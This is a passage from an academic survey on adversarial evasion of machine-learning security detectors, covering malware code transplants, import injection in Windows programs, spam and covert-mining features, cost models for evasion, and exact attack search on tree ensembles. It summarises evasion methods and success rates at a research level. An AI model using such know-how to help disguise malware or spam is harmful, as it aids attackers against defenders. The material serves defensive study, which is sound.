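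Pierazzi and colleagues designed their own attack to meet all four conditions. It mainly targeted DREBIN, a detector that records which permissions, web addresses and components an Android app contains and adds up a weight for each. Benign content can therefore cancel malicious evidence, as in the naive Bayes spam filters. The attack also targeted Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that caps the weights so that an attacker has to change more features.

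The attack copied working pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones. Each piece came with everything it needed to run, so it looked like ordinary software. The malicious app never ran the added code, so its behaviour stayed the same, but automatic analysis could not easily determine that the code was unused and remove it. The researchers measured each piece's side effects beforehand by putting it into an almost empty app. They rejected any piece that required a permission Android classes as dangerous.

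They trained and tested the detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and attacked only the malicious apps that each detector had caught. Every finished app evaded detection, but the researchers excluded cases where the software for transplanting code crashed. The software completed 89.5% of attempts in the easiest setting, getting just past DREBIN's threshold, and 73.3% in the hardest, making Sec-SVM confident that the app was benign. An attacker with the same software would have had these success rates, though the true limit is probably higher because the crashes were due to bugs.

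Sec-SVM's added protection against this attack did not make up for the extra malware it missed. Before any attack, it caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while DREBIN caught 5,330 (90%). Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but the finished apps were about as large and complex as those that evaded DREBIN, because one piece of code can add many features. Transplanting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features exaggerates how much work a defence creates for an attacker.

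Earlier attacks on Android detectors were less reliable. Grosse and colleagues added single lines to the file where an app declares its permissions and components, but a defender can find permissions that the app never uses and ignore them. Yang and colleagues also transplanted code, but their apps tended to break after ten or more changes, and evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50.

The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker. Tests in an emulator confirmed that the finished apps installed and started, but did not exercise every function. The attack also applies only to detectors that examine an app without running it, since monitoring the app's behaviour would reveal the same malicious activity. It remains a serious test within those limits, and Herzog and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare Android detectors.

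Pierazzi and colleagues added benign code to malicious apps mainly for convenience. Putting malicious code into a benign app would be the Android equivalent of reverse mimicry, and they say it would be straightforward with a dataset that marked which lines of each app were malicious.

### Adding imports to Windows programs

Dautartas and colleagues tested a simpler change to Windows malware. A Windows program contains a list of the operating system functions it uses, known as imports. Detectors often use this list as evidence because a program that encrypts files has different imports from a text editor. But anyone can add entries to the list without changing the program's existing code.

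The study used 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 were malware and the rest were benign software from five categories, such as office and security tools. The study described each file with 2,713 features, one for each import found in the collection. The detector combined several classifiers, including random forests, and caught 87.5% of the malware. The grey-box attacker had similar training data.

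For each malicious file, the attack identified the benign category it most resembled, and a neural network then chose which imports to add. Adding twenty imports reduced the share of malware caught from 87.5% to 30%. Of the files that evaded detection, 99% were classified in the intended category. Dautartas and colleagues suggest that malware mistaken for a security tool might receive more trust than other software, but they have not tested this. The choice of imports mattered as well as the number, since adding random imports or the most common ones worked less well than adding the network's choices at every quantity from 5 to 50.

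These detection rates are for the researchers' own detector, which used only a program's imports. A detector like the one trained on EMBER also uses a program's bytes and headers, so changing the imports alone would change only some of its inputs. Dautartas and colleagues modified real files and submitted them to VirusTotal, where the number of antivirus products that flagged a file fell by an average of 54.5%. Commercial products therefore share the weakness, but many still detected the malware. With a drop of that size, a file flagged by 40 products before the change would still be flagged by about 18 afterwards.

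The added imports may also be easy to remove, because the attack leaves the existing code unchanged and that code never calls the new functions. A defender could count only the imports that a program uses. Malware authors could respond by adding code that calls the new functions, but this would make the attack more like the Android transplants and harder to carry out without side effects.

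## What spammers and covert miners can change

Malware has to keep running after an attacker changes it, whereas spam and covert mining have to keep making money. A spammer needs people to reach a page that sells or steals something, and a covert miner needs to use website visitors' processors. A change that leaves the attack working can still make it less profitable.

The earlier comparison of XGBoost with a neural network used three public datasets, which cover spam links, spam accounts and mining pages. All the attacks in them date from 2019 or before.

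### Spam links and the servers behind them

Kwon, Baig and Akoglu (2017) collected about 15.8 million tweets from 1.08 million users. They labelled 186,526 of these as malicious tweets with spam links and 236,146 as benign by looking for accounts that Twitter had suspended, identifying benign users, and checking tweets and links by hand.

A spam link usually sends the visitor through a redirect chain, a path of several intermediate addresses leading to the landing page, which holds the harmful content. Chains that share addresses or servers form a larger network called a connected component. Suppose a spammer tweets three different links that all lead to one redirecting server, which forwards visitors to one landing page. Each tweet looks different, but all three links point to the same redirecting server, so their chains belong to the same component.

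Earlier detectors had relied heavily on the words in a tweet, so Kwon and colleagues wanted features that a spammer would have to spend money or effort to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 25 of these features from the public data.

| Group | Number | Examples | How a spammer could look more benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | 8 | Links into the busiest redirecting server; domains per landing-page server | Rent more servers, or run fewer spam pages |
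| Geography and variety | 6 | Distance the chain covers; number of countries and domains | Use machines close together, and fewer domains |
| Flexibility | 7 | Length of the chain; number of different starting links | Use shorter chains and fewer links, which are easier to block |
| Tweet content | 4 | Hashtags; mentions of other users; share of posts with a link | Edit the tweets, or add posts without links |

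A spammer can delete a hashtag in a second at no cost, but moving the landing page is harder because an ordinary hosting company may take it down. Spammers therefore rent servers from "bulletproof" hosts, which tolerate such content, and save money by putting many spam sites on each server. If one server holds 20 spam domains and benign servers typically hold two, the spammer must rent nine more servers or close 18 of the sites to match the benign servers. Spammers could use cheaper servers, but their pages would go offline more often.

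The distance between servers in a chain is also hard to change. Spammers use bulletproof servers and hacked computers wherever they can get them, so their chains often cross several continents, whereas benign chains mostly stay within one or two countries. To imitate benign chains, a spammer would have to buy machines near one another, which would cost more.

Spammers seem reluctant to change domains or move their servers. In text-message spam observed over five years, more than 40% of the domains were active for over 100 days, and the servers stayed in a few networks for months. This doesn't prove that moving is expensive, since spammers have little reason to move while nobody blocks their servers.

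Researchers disagree about how many of the 21 redirect features are hard to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues rated only three as hardest to change: the number of domains per landing-page server, the number of network addresses per landing page, and distance. They judged that a spammer could easily lower 14 of the 21. In 2021, Chen, Liao and colleagues classed all 21 as hard to change, because criminals buy and resell visitors through shared redirect networks that no single attacker controls.

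Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the 2021 paper called a feature high-cost if changing it was more than trivial. But a detector that relied on, say, the number of starting links would be much weaker if the first rating is right than if the second is. Both ratings rest on the researchers' knowledge of how spammers work, not on observations of spammers trying to change these features.

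Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a detector of 30 boosted trees with no protection against evasion, and it classified 99.38% of the test tweets correctly. It flagged about 630 of 71,070 benign tweets (a false positive rate of 0.89%) and missed roughly 150 of 55,732 malicious ones. It would probably do worse on new spam campaigns. The researchers split the tweets at random, so tweets from one campaign, with the same redirecting servers, could end up in both the training set and the test set.

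A spammer can also keep the same servers and hide them from the detector. In a 1% sample of tweets from one day in July 2011, 6,585 accounts spread links to a single site whose name suggested sunglasses. The site's redirect page sent visitors on to spam pages only under certain conditions. A detector has to follow a link to measure its redirect chain, and if its crawler doesn't meet the conditions, it records a shorter, more innocent-looking chain. This changes the values of the hosting features without the spammer renting new servers.

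*Shady Paths* describes a detector that combines the redirect chains of many users. This should make hiding harder, because the spammer has to show the real chain to any intended victim. The paper also criticises an earlier detector for using features of the Twitter profile that posted the link, which attackers can easily alter.

### Catching spam accounts with decoys

Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011), in *Seven Months with the Devils*, studied spam accounts, which they called content polluters. They ran 60 decoy accounts on Twitter from 30 December 2009 to 2 August 2010. The decoys posted random messages and recorded which users followed or contacted them, assuming that ordinary users had little reason to do so. They attracted about 36,000 candidates, and the researchers kept 22,223 after removing repeat visitors and accounts that Twitter had suspended almost immediately.

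Twitter eventually suspended only 23% of the accounts that the decoys caught, on average 18 days later. Lee and colleagues grouped the accounts by behaviour and inspected the groups to see what the unsuspended ones were doing. Some posted nearly identical messages, often inserting strangers' usernames so that the strangers would see them. Others mixed advertising with greetings and thanks. Still others behaved like ordinary users until they had enough followers, then began to post spam.

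The labels in the benign half of the dataset are less certain. This half consists of 19,276 randomly chosen users whose accounts were still active after three months. Most of the polluters had also avoided suspension, so staying active for three months is weak evidence that a user isn't a spammer. Lee and colleagues accept that the benign half may include some spammers, but expect such errors to make the detector look worse than it is.

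The two sets of accounts differed a good deal on average:

| Feature | Polluters | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 2,212 | 327 |
| Rate of change in accounts followed | 29.6 | 1.5 |
| Age of account in days | 279 | 506 |
| Links per tweet | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Usernames mentioned per tweet | 0.20 | 0.51 |

A random forest trained on these and other features caught 98.6% of the polluters and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the ordinary users. The most informative feature, which is not in the table, was the spread of the numerical Twitter IDs of the accounts each user followed. Polluters followed people more or less at random, so these IDs varied more than usual.

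Lee and colleagues also tested what would happen if spammers learned to disguise a whole group of features, by retraining the forest without each group in turn. Without the features of an account's social network, such as the number of accounts followed, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.4%, and the false positive rate rose to 5.3%. They concluded that a spammer could not avoid detection by changing only one kind of behaviour.

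The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a forest retrained without some features relies on the ones that remain. In an evasion, the forest still uses the features that the attacker has changed, which can harm detection much more.

### How spam accounts disguise themselves

The polluters were already trying to look ordinary in 2010. They posted only about four tweets a day, which Lee and colleagues took to be an attempt to avoid suspension.

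Spammers had more trouble hiding how they found an audience. On Twitter, people often follow those who follow them, so a spammer can gain followers for free by following thousands of strangers. This leaves the account following far more people than follow it back, so the spammer then unfollows some of them to bring the two numbers closer. One account followed 35,230 users and had 33,315 followers, and both numbers kept changing as it followed and unfollowed people.

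Spammers, like malware authors, are hampered by the side effects of their changes. Balancing the two numbers makes one feature look more normal but makes another, the rate of change in accounts followed, look more suspicious. That rate was the second most informative feature in the study, because ordinary users seldom follow and unfollow people in large numbers.

A spammer who doesn't need followers can avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues tested a version of their detector on 2,833 accounts that Twitter had suspended after users reported them, and it missed 46. Of the missed accounts with enough history to judge, most had contacted people by mentioning their usernames rather than following them. The training data was bound to under-represent such accounts, since many of the polluters in it had been identified because they followed a decoy.

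Later research found a newer generation of spam accounts that existing methods detected poorly. Some researchers responded by looking for suspicious behaviour in groups of accounts. One operator often uses many accounts for the same purpose, so group behaviour may be harder to disguise than a single profile.

### The price of a convincing account

Chen, Liao and colleagues rebuilt 15 features from the same dataset. Some important data were missing, and their first models had a false positive rate of 6%. They reduced it to about 2% on the training data by giving the malicious accounts less weight, but the models then missed more spammers. This change in weighting is probably the main reason their XGBoost model caught only 87% of spam accounts. The spread of numerical IDs, the best feature in the original study, is not among the 15.

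They considered eight of the features easy to change. Six concern tweets, for example the number per day and the share that contain links. The other two are the lengths of the profile description and the username, though the username's length counts as easy to change only if it is at least five characters.

Even an easy change can have drawbacks. A polluter who posts four tweets a day with 0.65 links per tweet spreads 2.6 links a day. To match the ordinary rate of 0.21 links per tweet, the polluter can cut this to 0.84 links a day, losing two-thirds of the advertising, or add about eight tweets a day without links. Adding tweets takes little effort if a program writes them, but it triples the number of tweets, which the detector also measures.

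To find out what the harder changes cost, Chen, Liao and colleagues collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum.

| Length of username | Average price |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 characters | $1,598 |
| 5 or more characters | $298 |
| Not stated | $148 |

Prices also rose with the number of followers, which the sellers listed in steps from 500 to 250,000.

These are among the few actual prices in research on evasion, but they are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. Most of the advertisements didn't state the length of the username. The averages also don't separate the effect of a short name from that of other features, so an account with a three-letter name may have cost more partly because it was older or had more followers.

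The prices are also only an upper limit on what a spammer has to spend, because spammers can get the same feature value in other ways. The polluters in the decoy study had an average of 2,163 followers, while most ordinary users had between 100 and 1,000. Many had probably gained these followers by following people who followed them back. A detector that used a high follower count as a sign of legitimacy would therefore have classified many of these spammers as legitimate, unless it also used the number of people they followed and how quickly that number changed.

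Some of the 15 features have probably become weaker since 2010. One measures how similar an account's tweets are to one another, which helped identify spammers because they used to post the same text repeatedly. A language model can reword an advertisement for every post at very little cost, and it can also write harmless tweets to lower the share of tweets with links. It cannot make an account older or make thousands of strangers follow it. The social network features have therefore probably weakened less than the text features, although accounts run by language models can also hold conversations and may attract real followers that way.

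This has become harder for outsiders to check. Lee and colleagues collected up to 200 recent tweets and the follower network for each account, and recorded its number of followers every hour. Twitter, now called X, withdrew most free access to its data in 2023, which makes such a study expensive to repeat. X still has all the data, so the loss affects independent researchers much more than the platform's own detectors.

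### Web pages that mine cryptocurrency

Mining means running a hash function on one input after another until a result meets the cryptocurrency's rule. The expected income is proportional to the number of attempts. A covert mining page makes its visitors' browsers do this work, and the visitors pay for the electricity.

Kharraz, Ma and colleagues (2019) built *Outguard*, a detector for covert mining pages, and proposed seven features. Chen, Liao and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 2,000 benign pages and 2,000 mining pages built with 12 families of mining software.

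| Feature | What it records | What a miner loses by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | Whether the page uses a function on a prepared list | Nothing |
| WebAssembly | Whether it uses a code format that runs at nearly the speed of an ordinary program | Speed |
| Web workers | How many background threads it starts | Use of several processor cores |
| Parallel functions | Whether several threads run the same task | Use of several processor cores |
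| WebSocket | Whether it uses a type of connection that saves network traffic | Efficient communication with the server |
| MessageLoop load | How many events it generates in managing threads | Some coordination between threads |
| PostMessage load | How many messages the threads send to report on their work | Frequent reports |

Chen, Liao and colleagues considered only the first feature trivial to change. A miner can rename the hash function, and the detector will no longer find it on the list. The function still performs the same calculation at the same speed, and the miner earns the same income.

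Doing without parallel computation costs the miner much more. If a visitor's computer has eight cores that can each make 50 attempts per second, a page with eight web workers makes 400 attempts per second. With one worker it makes 50, so the miner loses seven-eighths of the income from that visitor. Without WebAssembly, each attempt would also take longer.

The two message counts may be easier to change than the researchers assumed. A worker could save up its results and report them in fewer messages, with perhaps very little loss to the miner. But this would not change the number of workers or the use of WebAssembly.

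Covert miners can try other kinds of disguise, but these have limited effect on the seven features. A page can throttle itself, using only part of the processor so that the visitor doesn't notice a slow computer or a noisy fan. At half speed it earns half as much. Throttling may reduce the two message counts, but it doesn't change the other five features. Obfuscation, which means scrambling the program text so that a scanner can't read it, might hide the name of the hash function. But the page still has to start its workers when it runs, and a detector that monitors the browser can count them.

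A miner can also defeat a blocklist of mining addresses by relaying the traffic through its own server. This has no direct effect on *Outguard*'s features, because none of them records which server the page contacts. The relay costs the miner some money, but probably far less than the income lost by giving up seven of eight cores.

At least on this dataset, a detector can work without the hash function, the one feature that miners can change without effort. One of the XGBoost models that Chen, Liao and colleagues trained never split on it, so renaming the function would not have affected the model. Using only features that are harder to change, the model still caught 99.8% of the mining pages, with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

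The dataset is easy, though. The researchers split the pages at random, so the test probably contained few kinds of mining software that the detector hadn't already seen. The test had about 600 benign pages, so a false positive rate of 0.3% amounts to two pages. Legitimate pages such as browser games may also need WebAssembly and several workers, as miners do, but the 2,000 benign pages in the dataset may include few such games.

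As with PDFrate, false alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use. If one page in 1,000 were mining, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about three to one. The operator could require a higher score before raising an alarm, but that would make it easier for miners to pass as benign by using fewer workers.

The dataset also reflects the mining software in use before March 2019, when Coinhive, the best-known supplier of mining scripts, closed. A newer script may use a hash function that was never on the list and so evade that feature unintentionally. Miners still need speed, so web workers and WebAssembly should still be useful signs of mining, but a detector would have to be tested on recent pages to measure how well these signs now separate miners from other programs that run in a browser.

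## How to measure the cost of an evasion

Researchers need to measure how hard a detector is to evade in order to compare two detectors or tell whether a defence has helped. They often use the evasion distance, the size of the smallest change in the features that makes the detector misclassify a given input. This distance depends on how they measure the size of a change, and the usual measures leave out most of what makes evasion expensive for a spammer or a covert miner.

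### The usual distances

Researchers usually rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If x is the original list of features and x̃ is the changed list, the four common distances are

$$L_0 = \text{number of features } j \text{ with } \tilde{x}_j \neq x_j \qquad L_1 = \sum_j |\tilde{x}_j - x_j|$$

$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j (\tilde{x}_j - x_j)^2} \qquad L_\infty = \max_j |\tilde{x}_j - x_j|$$

L0 counts the changed features, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. If an evasion raises one feature by 0.06 and another by 0.03, L0 is 2, L1 is 0.09, L2 is 0.067 and L∞ is 0.06.

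These distances became standard in research on images, where every feature is the brightness or colour of a pixel and the attacker wants a change too small for a person to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that neither condition holds for tabular data. Their example is a fraud detector that uses the payment amount and the device that sent the payment. It makes little sense to ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. A fraudster who can raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 without setting off the detector has no reason to keep the change small.

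The distances also count equal changes on the 0-to-1 scale the same for every feature, whether the spammer deletes hashtags or rents new servers. Raising a feature counts the same as lowering it, although removing a signature from a malicious program is much easier than adding one from Microsoft. Under L∞, changing one feature by 0.06 also gives the same distance as changing 25 features by 0.06 each.

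A detector can therefore look more robust than it is. In their work on cost-aware trees, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four data points and a split chosen to withstand equal changes in every direction. The split classifies 75% of the points correctly under the attack it was designed for, but only 50% when the attacker can raise one feature further than the design assumed.

### Prices, rules and graphs

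Lowd and Meek had already proposed a cost that differs between features:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here xᵃ is the input the attacker would ideally use, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from the message would probably cost more than removing most other words. If every a_i is 1, the formula gives the L1 distance. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the detector labels benign.

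Giving each feature its own cost per unit of change can alter which evasion is best. Suppose a spammer has to lower a filter's score by 3. Each unit of change in feature A lowers the score by 3 and costs 6, while each unit of change in feature B lowers it by 1 and costs 1. The spammer can change A by one unit at a cost of 6 or B by three units at a cost of 3, so the evasion with the larger L1 distance costs less. Lowd and Meek show that when a detector adds up weighted continuous features, the attacker can always reach the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost per unit. Their formula still assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it.

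*Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a set of rules and a budget K. Each rule has a cost k and lets the attacker add an amount within a given range to one feature when that feature has certain values. The attacker can combine and repeat rules until the budget runs out. In an example from *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020), an attacker with a budget of 10 uses a rule of cost 5 to change the input (6, 8) to (5, 8), which flips the tree's prediction.

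Rules can describe limits that a distance cannot. If no rule lowers a feature, the attacker can't lower it. A rule could also let a spammer change a username's length only if the username has at least five characters. But each use of a rule costs the same whether the attacker moves the feature a little or as far as the rule allows. Rules therefore suit a fixed cost, such as a one-off purchase, better than a cost that grows steadily with the size of the change, which would need many small rules.

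Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, use a graph to measure the cost of an evasion. Each node is an input the attacker could produce, and each edge is a change with an assigned cost. The cost of an evasion is the total along the lowest-cost path from the original input to one that the detector misclassifies. In their toy example, a Twitter bot has two features, the account's age in days and its number of replies. Changing either by one has a cost of 1, so making the account three days older has a cost of 3.

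The graph can leave out impossible inputs, such as a program that no longer runs, and its prices can be in dollars. However, someone has to list the possible changes and price each one. Chen and colleagues point out that the method can find the cheapest evasion only with a detailed analysis of these costs.

### Cost factors and the box constraint

Chen and colleagues ask an expert only for a rough ranking of how hard each feature is to raise and to lower. They suggest five factors for the expert to consider.

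| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Economic | A new domain costs less than a new server |
| Functionality | A mining page that gives up its hash function can no longer mine |
| Suspiciousness | An account that tweets more than 99% of users is easier to catch |
| Direction | Adding unneeded libraries to a program is easier than removing useful ones |
| Starting sample | Changing a benign file, as in reverse mimicry, may cost more or less than changing a malicious one |

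The expert then rates the cost of raising and the cost of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. For the spam-link detector, Chen and colleagues rated the cost of lowering an account's number of tweets as negligible but the cost of raising it as medium, because a sudden flood of tweets looks suspicious. They rated the cost of raising the number of domains per landing-page server as negligible and the cost of lowering it as high.

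These ratings determine a cost-driven constraint, which is the range over which an attacker of limited means can move each feature. In its simplest form, the box constraint, feature j can take any value in

$$[\,x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j\,]$$

where l_j is the furthest the attacker can lower the feature and h_j the furthest the attacker can raise it. One of the boxes that Chen and colleagues tried allowed changes of 0.12 at negligible cost, 0.06 at low cost, 0.03 at medium cost and none at high cost. An account with a tweet count of 0.40 on the rescaled range could therefore move anywhere from 0.28 to 0.43.

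The constraint can depend on the feature's current value, or allow changes to malicious inputs but not to benign ones, so it doesn't have to be a box with fixed sides. Chen and colleagues use this constraint to choose splits during training.

### The weighted attack cost

A box limits the attacker but doesn't measure how much a particular evasion costs. For that, Chen and colleagues extend Lowd and Meek's formula with separate weights for the two directions:

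$$\text{cost} = \sum_j \left[\, w_j^{+}\max(\tilde{x}_j - x_j,\,0) + w_j^{-}\max(x_j - \tilde{x}_j,\,0) \,\right]$$

The weight w⁺ is the cost per unit of raising a feature, and w⁻ is the cost per unit of lowering it. The weights are inversely proportional to the sides of the box. For negligible, low, medium and high cost, the sides are 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0, so the weights are 1, 2, 4 and infinity.

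Suppose a spammer evades a detector by lengthening the redirect chain by 0.06, at negligible cost (weight 1), and raising the number of tweets by 0.03, at medium cost (weight 4). The attack cost is 1 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.18, though the L∞ distance is only 0.06. The table compares this evasion with two other invented ones, using the cost ratings from the spam-link detector.

| Evasion | L0 | L1 | L∞ | Attack cost |
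|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain length +0.06, tweets +0.03 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Chain length −0.06, tweets −0.03 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Domains per landing-page server −0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Infinite |

The first two evasions are the same size by every distance measure but differ in cost because they go in opposite directions. The third is the smallest by every measure, but its cost under these weights exceeds any attacker's budget.

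Kireev and colleagues object that a separate limit on each feature ignores the total cost of an attack. With the numbers above, moving any one feature to the edge of the box costs 0.12 (1 × 0.12, 2 × 0.06 or 4 × 0.03), so moving all 25 features of the spam-link detector that far costs 3.0. The box allows both attacks, although the second costs 25 times as much. A detector that withstands every change in the box is therefore safe from any attacker with a total budget of 0.12, but it also withstands combinations of changes that would exceed that budget. Chen and colleagues leave adding a total budget to future work.

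### When evasion stops paying

Kireev and colleagues measure costs in money where they can, and compare them with what the attacker stands to gain. If g is the gain from a successful evasion and c is its cost, the attacker's profit, which they call utility, is

$$u = g - c$$

The attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the gain g doesn't depend on how the attacker disguises the input, this is equivalent to giving each input its own budget of g − τ.

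One cost model for card fraud prices a change of device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at about $20, roughly the price on darknet markets. The fraudster's gain is the amount of the payment. If evasion requires a new device type and a new type of card, it costs $20.10. A fraudster who wants at least $10 in profit will therefore disguise a $200 payment, which leaves $179.90, but not a $25 payment, which leaves $4.90. The change in the features may be identical for both payments.

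The same approach can account for suspiciousness. If an evasion carries a 10% risk of losing an account worth $300, the attacker can subtract the expected loss of $30 from the gain. The approach also works for a covert miner who gives up seven of eight processor cores, which costs nothing up front but reduces income.

Cost doesn't always rise in proportion to the change, though the weighted formula assumes it does. Kireev and colleagues also studied loan applications, where an applicant can raise their credit score by paying someone with a better score to share their credit. In their model, each deal moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1 and costs an illustrative $10,000. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, while a linear cost would make the first change five times as expensive.

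### Wrong and outdated costs

All these cost models rely on expert judgement, which may be wrong. The weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity follow from the sides of the box, which Chen and colleagues varied to find a good balance between accuracy and robustness. Because the weights are not based on measured prices, an attack cost of 0.18 is useful only for comparing evasions under the same weights.

Rescaling is also a problem because a change of 0.03 in the number of tweets means 3% of the largest value in the data. One extremely active account could therefore raise that change from a few hundred tweets to many thousands, even if the weight stayed the same.

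Experts can also disagree about a single feature. Chen and colleagues rated a mining page's hash function as high-cost to remove if the miner can't rename it, but Chen, Liao and colleagues later rated the same feature as trivial to change. The two groups also disagreed about most of the redirect features of spam links.

The choice of weights can change the results considerably. Chen and colleagues scored each of their detectors under four sets of weights, one of which gave both medium- and high-cost changes a weight of 3. Under that set, the third evasion in the table costs 0.03 instead of infinity and now has the lowest cost of the three. Two of the trained detectors had average attack costs of 0.051 and 0.090 under the same set, so the second looked nearly twice as hard to evade as the first. Under the weights 1, 2, 4 and infinity, their costs were almost the same (0.099 and 0.104).

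Ordinary distances, like expert rankings of how hard each feature is to change, depend on judgement. Someone who uses L∞ still has to decide how large a change to guard against, and also assumes that all features are equally easy to change and as easy to increase as to decrease. For spam links, that assumption is almost certainly less accurate than a rough expert ranking.

Kireev and colleagues add that the defender needs only a lower bound on costs, because a detector that withstands every attack affordable at the estimated prices also withstands attackers who have to pay more. This is correct, but costs can fall below the bound. Language models have made it cheaper to reword tweets, for example, so an estimate that was safely low in 2010 may now be too high. A defender could assume very low costs for everything, but the detector could then hardly rely on any feature.

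Rating features also takes work. The spam-link detector has only 25 features, while the EMBER2024 detector for Windows programs has over 2,500. For large detectors, Chen and colleagues suggest rating similar features as a group, or setting one default limit and separate limits only for selected features.

Kireev and colleagues tested what happens when the defender's estimates are wrong, using neural networks rather than tree ensembles. Detectors trained against an attacker with a small budget still let one with a much larger budget make high profits. On the loan data, training against attackers with a fixed budget did little to stop those seeking a profit, and in one case it increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers also gave some protection against those with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the attacker's goal is unknown. They acknowledge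 that the defender must still estimate the attacker's costs and the value of each successful attack.

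## Finding the cheapest evasion of a tree ensemble

After choosing a distance or an attack cost, researchers must find the evasion that minimises it. For a neural network, they usually follow the gradient, which doesn't show whether a smaller change exists. For a tree ensemble, they can often compute the smallest change exactly, although no known method does this quickly for every ensemble.

### Why gradients fail on trees

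Consider an invented detector with three trees of one split each. Tree A votes +1 (malicious) if x₁ ≥ 0.4 and −1 otherwise. Tree B does the same at x₁ ≥ 0.6, and tree C at x₂ ≥ 0.5. The detector flags an input if the votes add up to more than 0. The splits divide the feature space into six boxes with these scores:

| | x₁ below 0.4 | x₁ from 0.4 to just below 0.6 | x₁ at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
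| x₂ at least 0.5 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| x₂ below 0.5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The input (0.7, 0.6) scores +3. Lowering x₁ from 0.7 to 0.69 leaves the score at +3, so the gradient is zero, as it is inside every box. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, and then it drops by 2 in a single step.

To find the smallest change that evades the detector, the attacker only has to consider the point in each box nearest to the original input. Three boxes have negative scores.

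| Evasion | Score | L0 | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ just below 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₁ just below 0.6 and x₂ just below 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| x₁ just below 0.4 and x₂ just below 0.5 | −3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Under L0, the smallest evasion lowers x₁ alone by 0.3. Under L1 and L∞, lowering both features by 0.1 is a smaller change.

A person can check six boxes by hand, but 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these are impossible, since no input can have x₁ below 0.4 in one tree and above 0.6 in another, but far too many remain to check one by one.

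### Why no method is fast for every ensemble

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved that finding the smallest evasion is NP-hard. A method that did it quickly for every ensemble could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Kantchelian and colleagues use one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, in their proof. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the solver has to set the variables so that every clause holds. The proof turns each clause into a tree that tests its three variables. If the puzzle has 13 clauses, each tree outputs +1 when its clause holds and −13 when it doesn't. Settings that satisfy all 13 clauses score +13, and a single failed clause lowers the total to 12 − 13 = −1. Finding any input with a positive score therefore solves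 the puzzle.

The proof concerns the worst case. Boosting and random forests don't build trees to encode puzzles, so the ensembles they produce may be much easier to search. A single tree is always easy to search. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a method whose running time grows linearly with the size of the tree. It finds the box of inputs that reach each leaf, measures the distance from the original input to each box, and picks the nearest leaf with the other label.

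### Writing the problem as a program

Kantchelian and colleagues express the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some yes-or-no variables. General-purpose software can solve it.

The program has a variable p for each different split, equal to 1 if the changed input falls below the threshold and 0 otherwise. In the three-tree example, p_A stands for "x₁ is below 0.4", p_B for "x₁ is below 0.6" and p_C for "x₂ is below 0.5". A number below 0.4 is also below 0.6, so the program needs the rule

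$$p_A \le p_B$$

Without it, the solver could choose an input that doesn't exist.

The program also has a variable ℓ for each leaf, equal to 1 if the changed input ends up there. More rules connect the leaves to the splits. Take a shortened version of the earlier PDF tree, which first tests whether a file has fewer than four pages and then, for short files only, whether it contains JavaScript. Its leaves are ℓ₁ (short with JavaScript), ℓ₂ (short without) and ℓ₃ (longer). With p_pages equal to 1 for a short file and p_JS equal to 1 for a file with JavaScript, the rules are

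$$\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 = 1, \qquad \ell_1 + \ell_2 = p_{\text{pages}}, \qquad \ell_1 \le p_{\text{JS}} \le 1 - \ell_2$$

If the file is short and has JavaScript, ℓ₃ and ℓ₂ must both be 0, so ℓ₁ must be 1. If the file is long, ℓ₃ is 1 and p_JS can take either value, because the file never reaches the JavaScript test. Once the solver has fixed the splits, the rules force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so the solver only has to branch on the splits.

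Another rule requires the wrong label. If v_i is the output of leaf i, a flagged input evades detection when

$$\sum_i v_i \ell_i \le 0$$

In the three-tree example, each tree contributes 1 − 2p. The condition becomes 3 − 2(p_A + p_B + p_C) ≤ 0, so at least two of the three variables must be 1.

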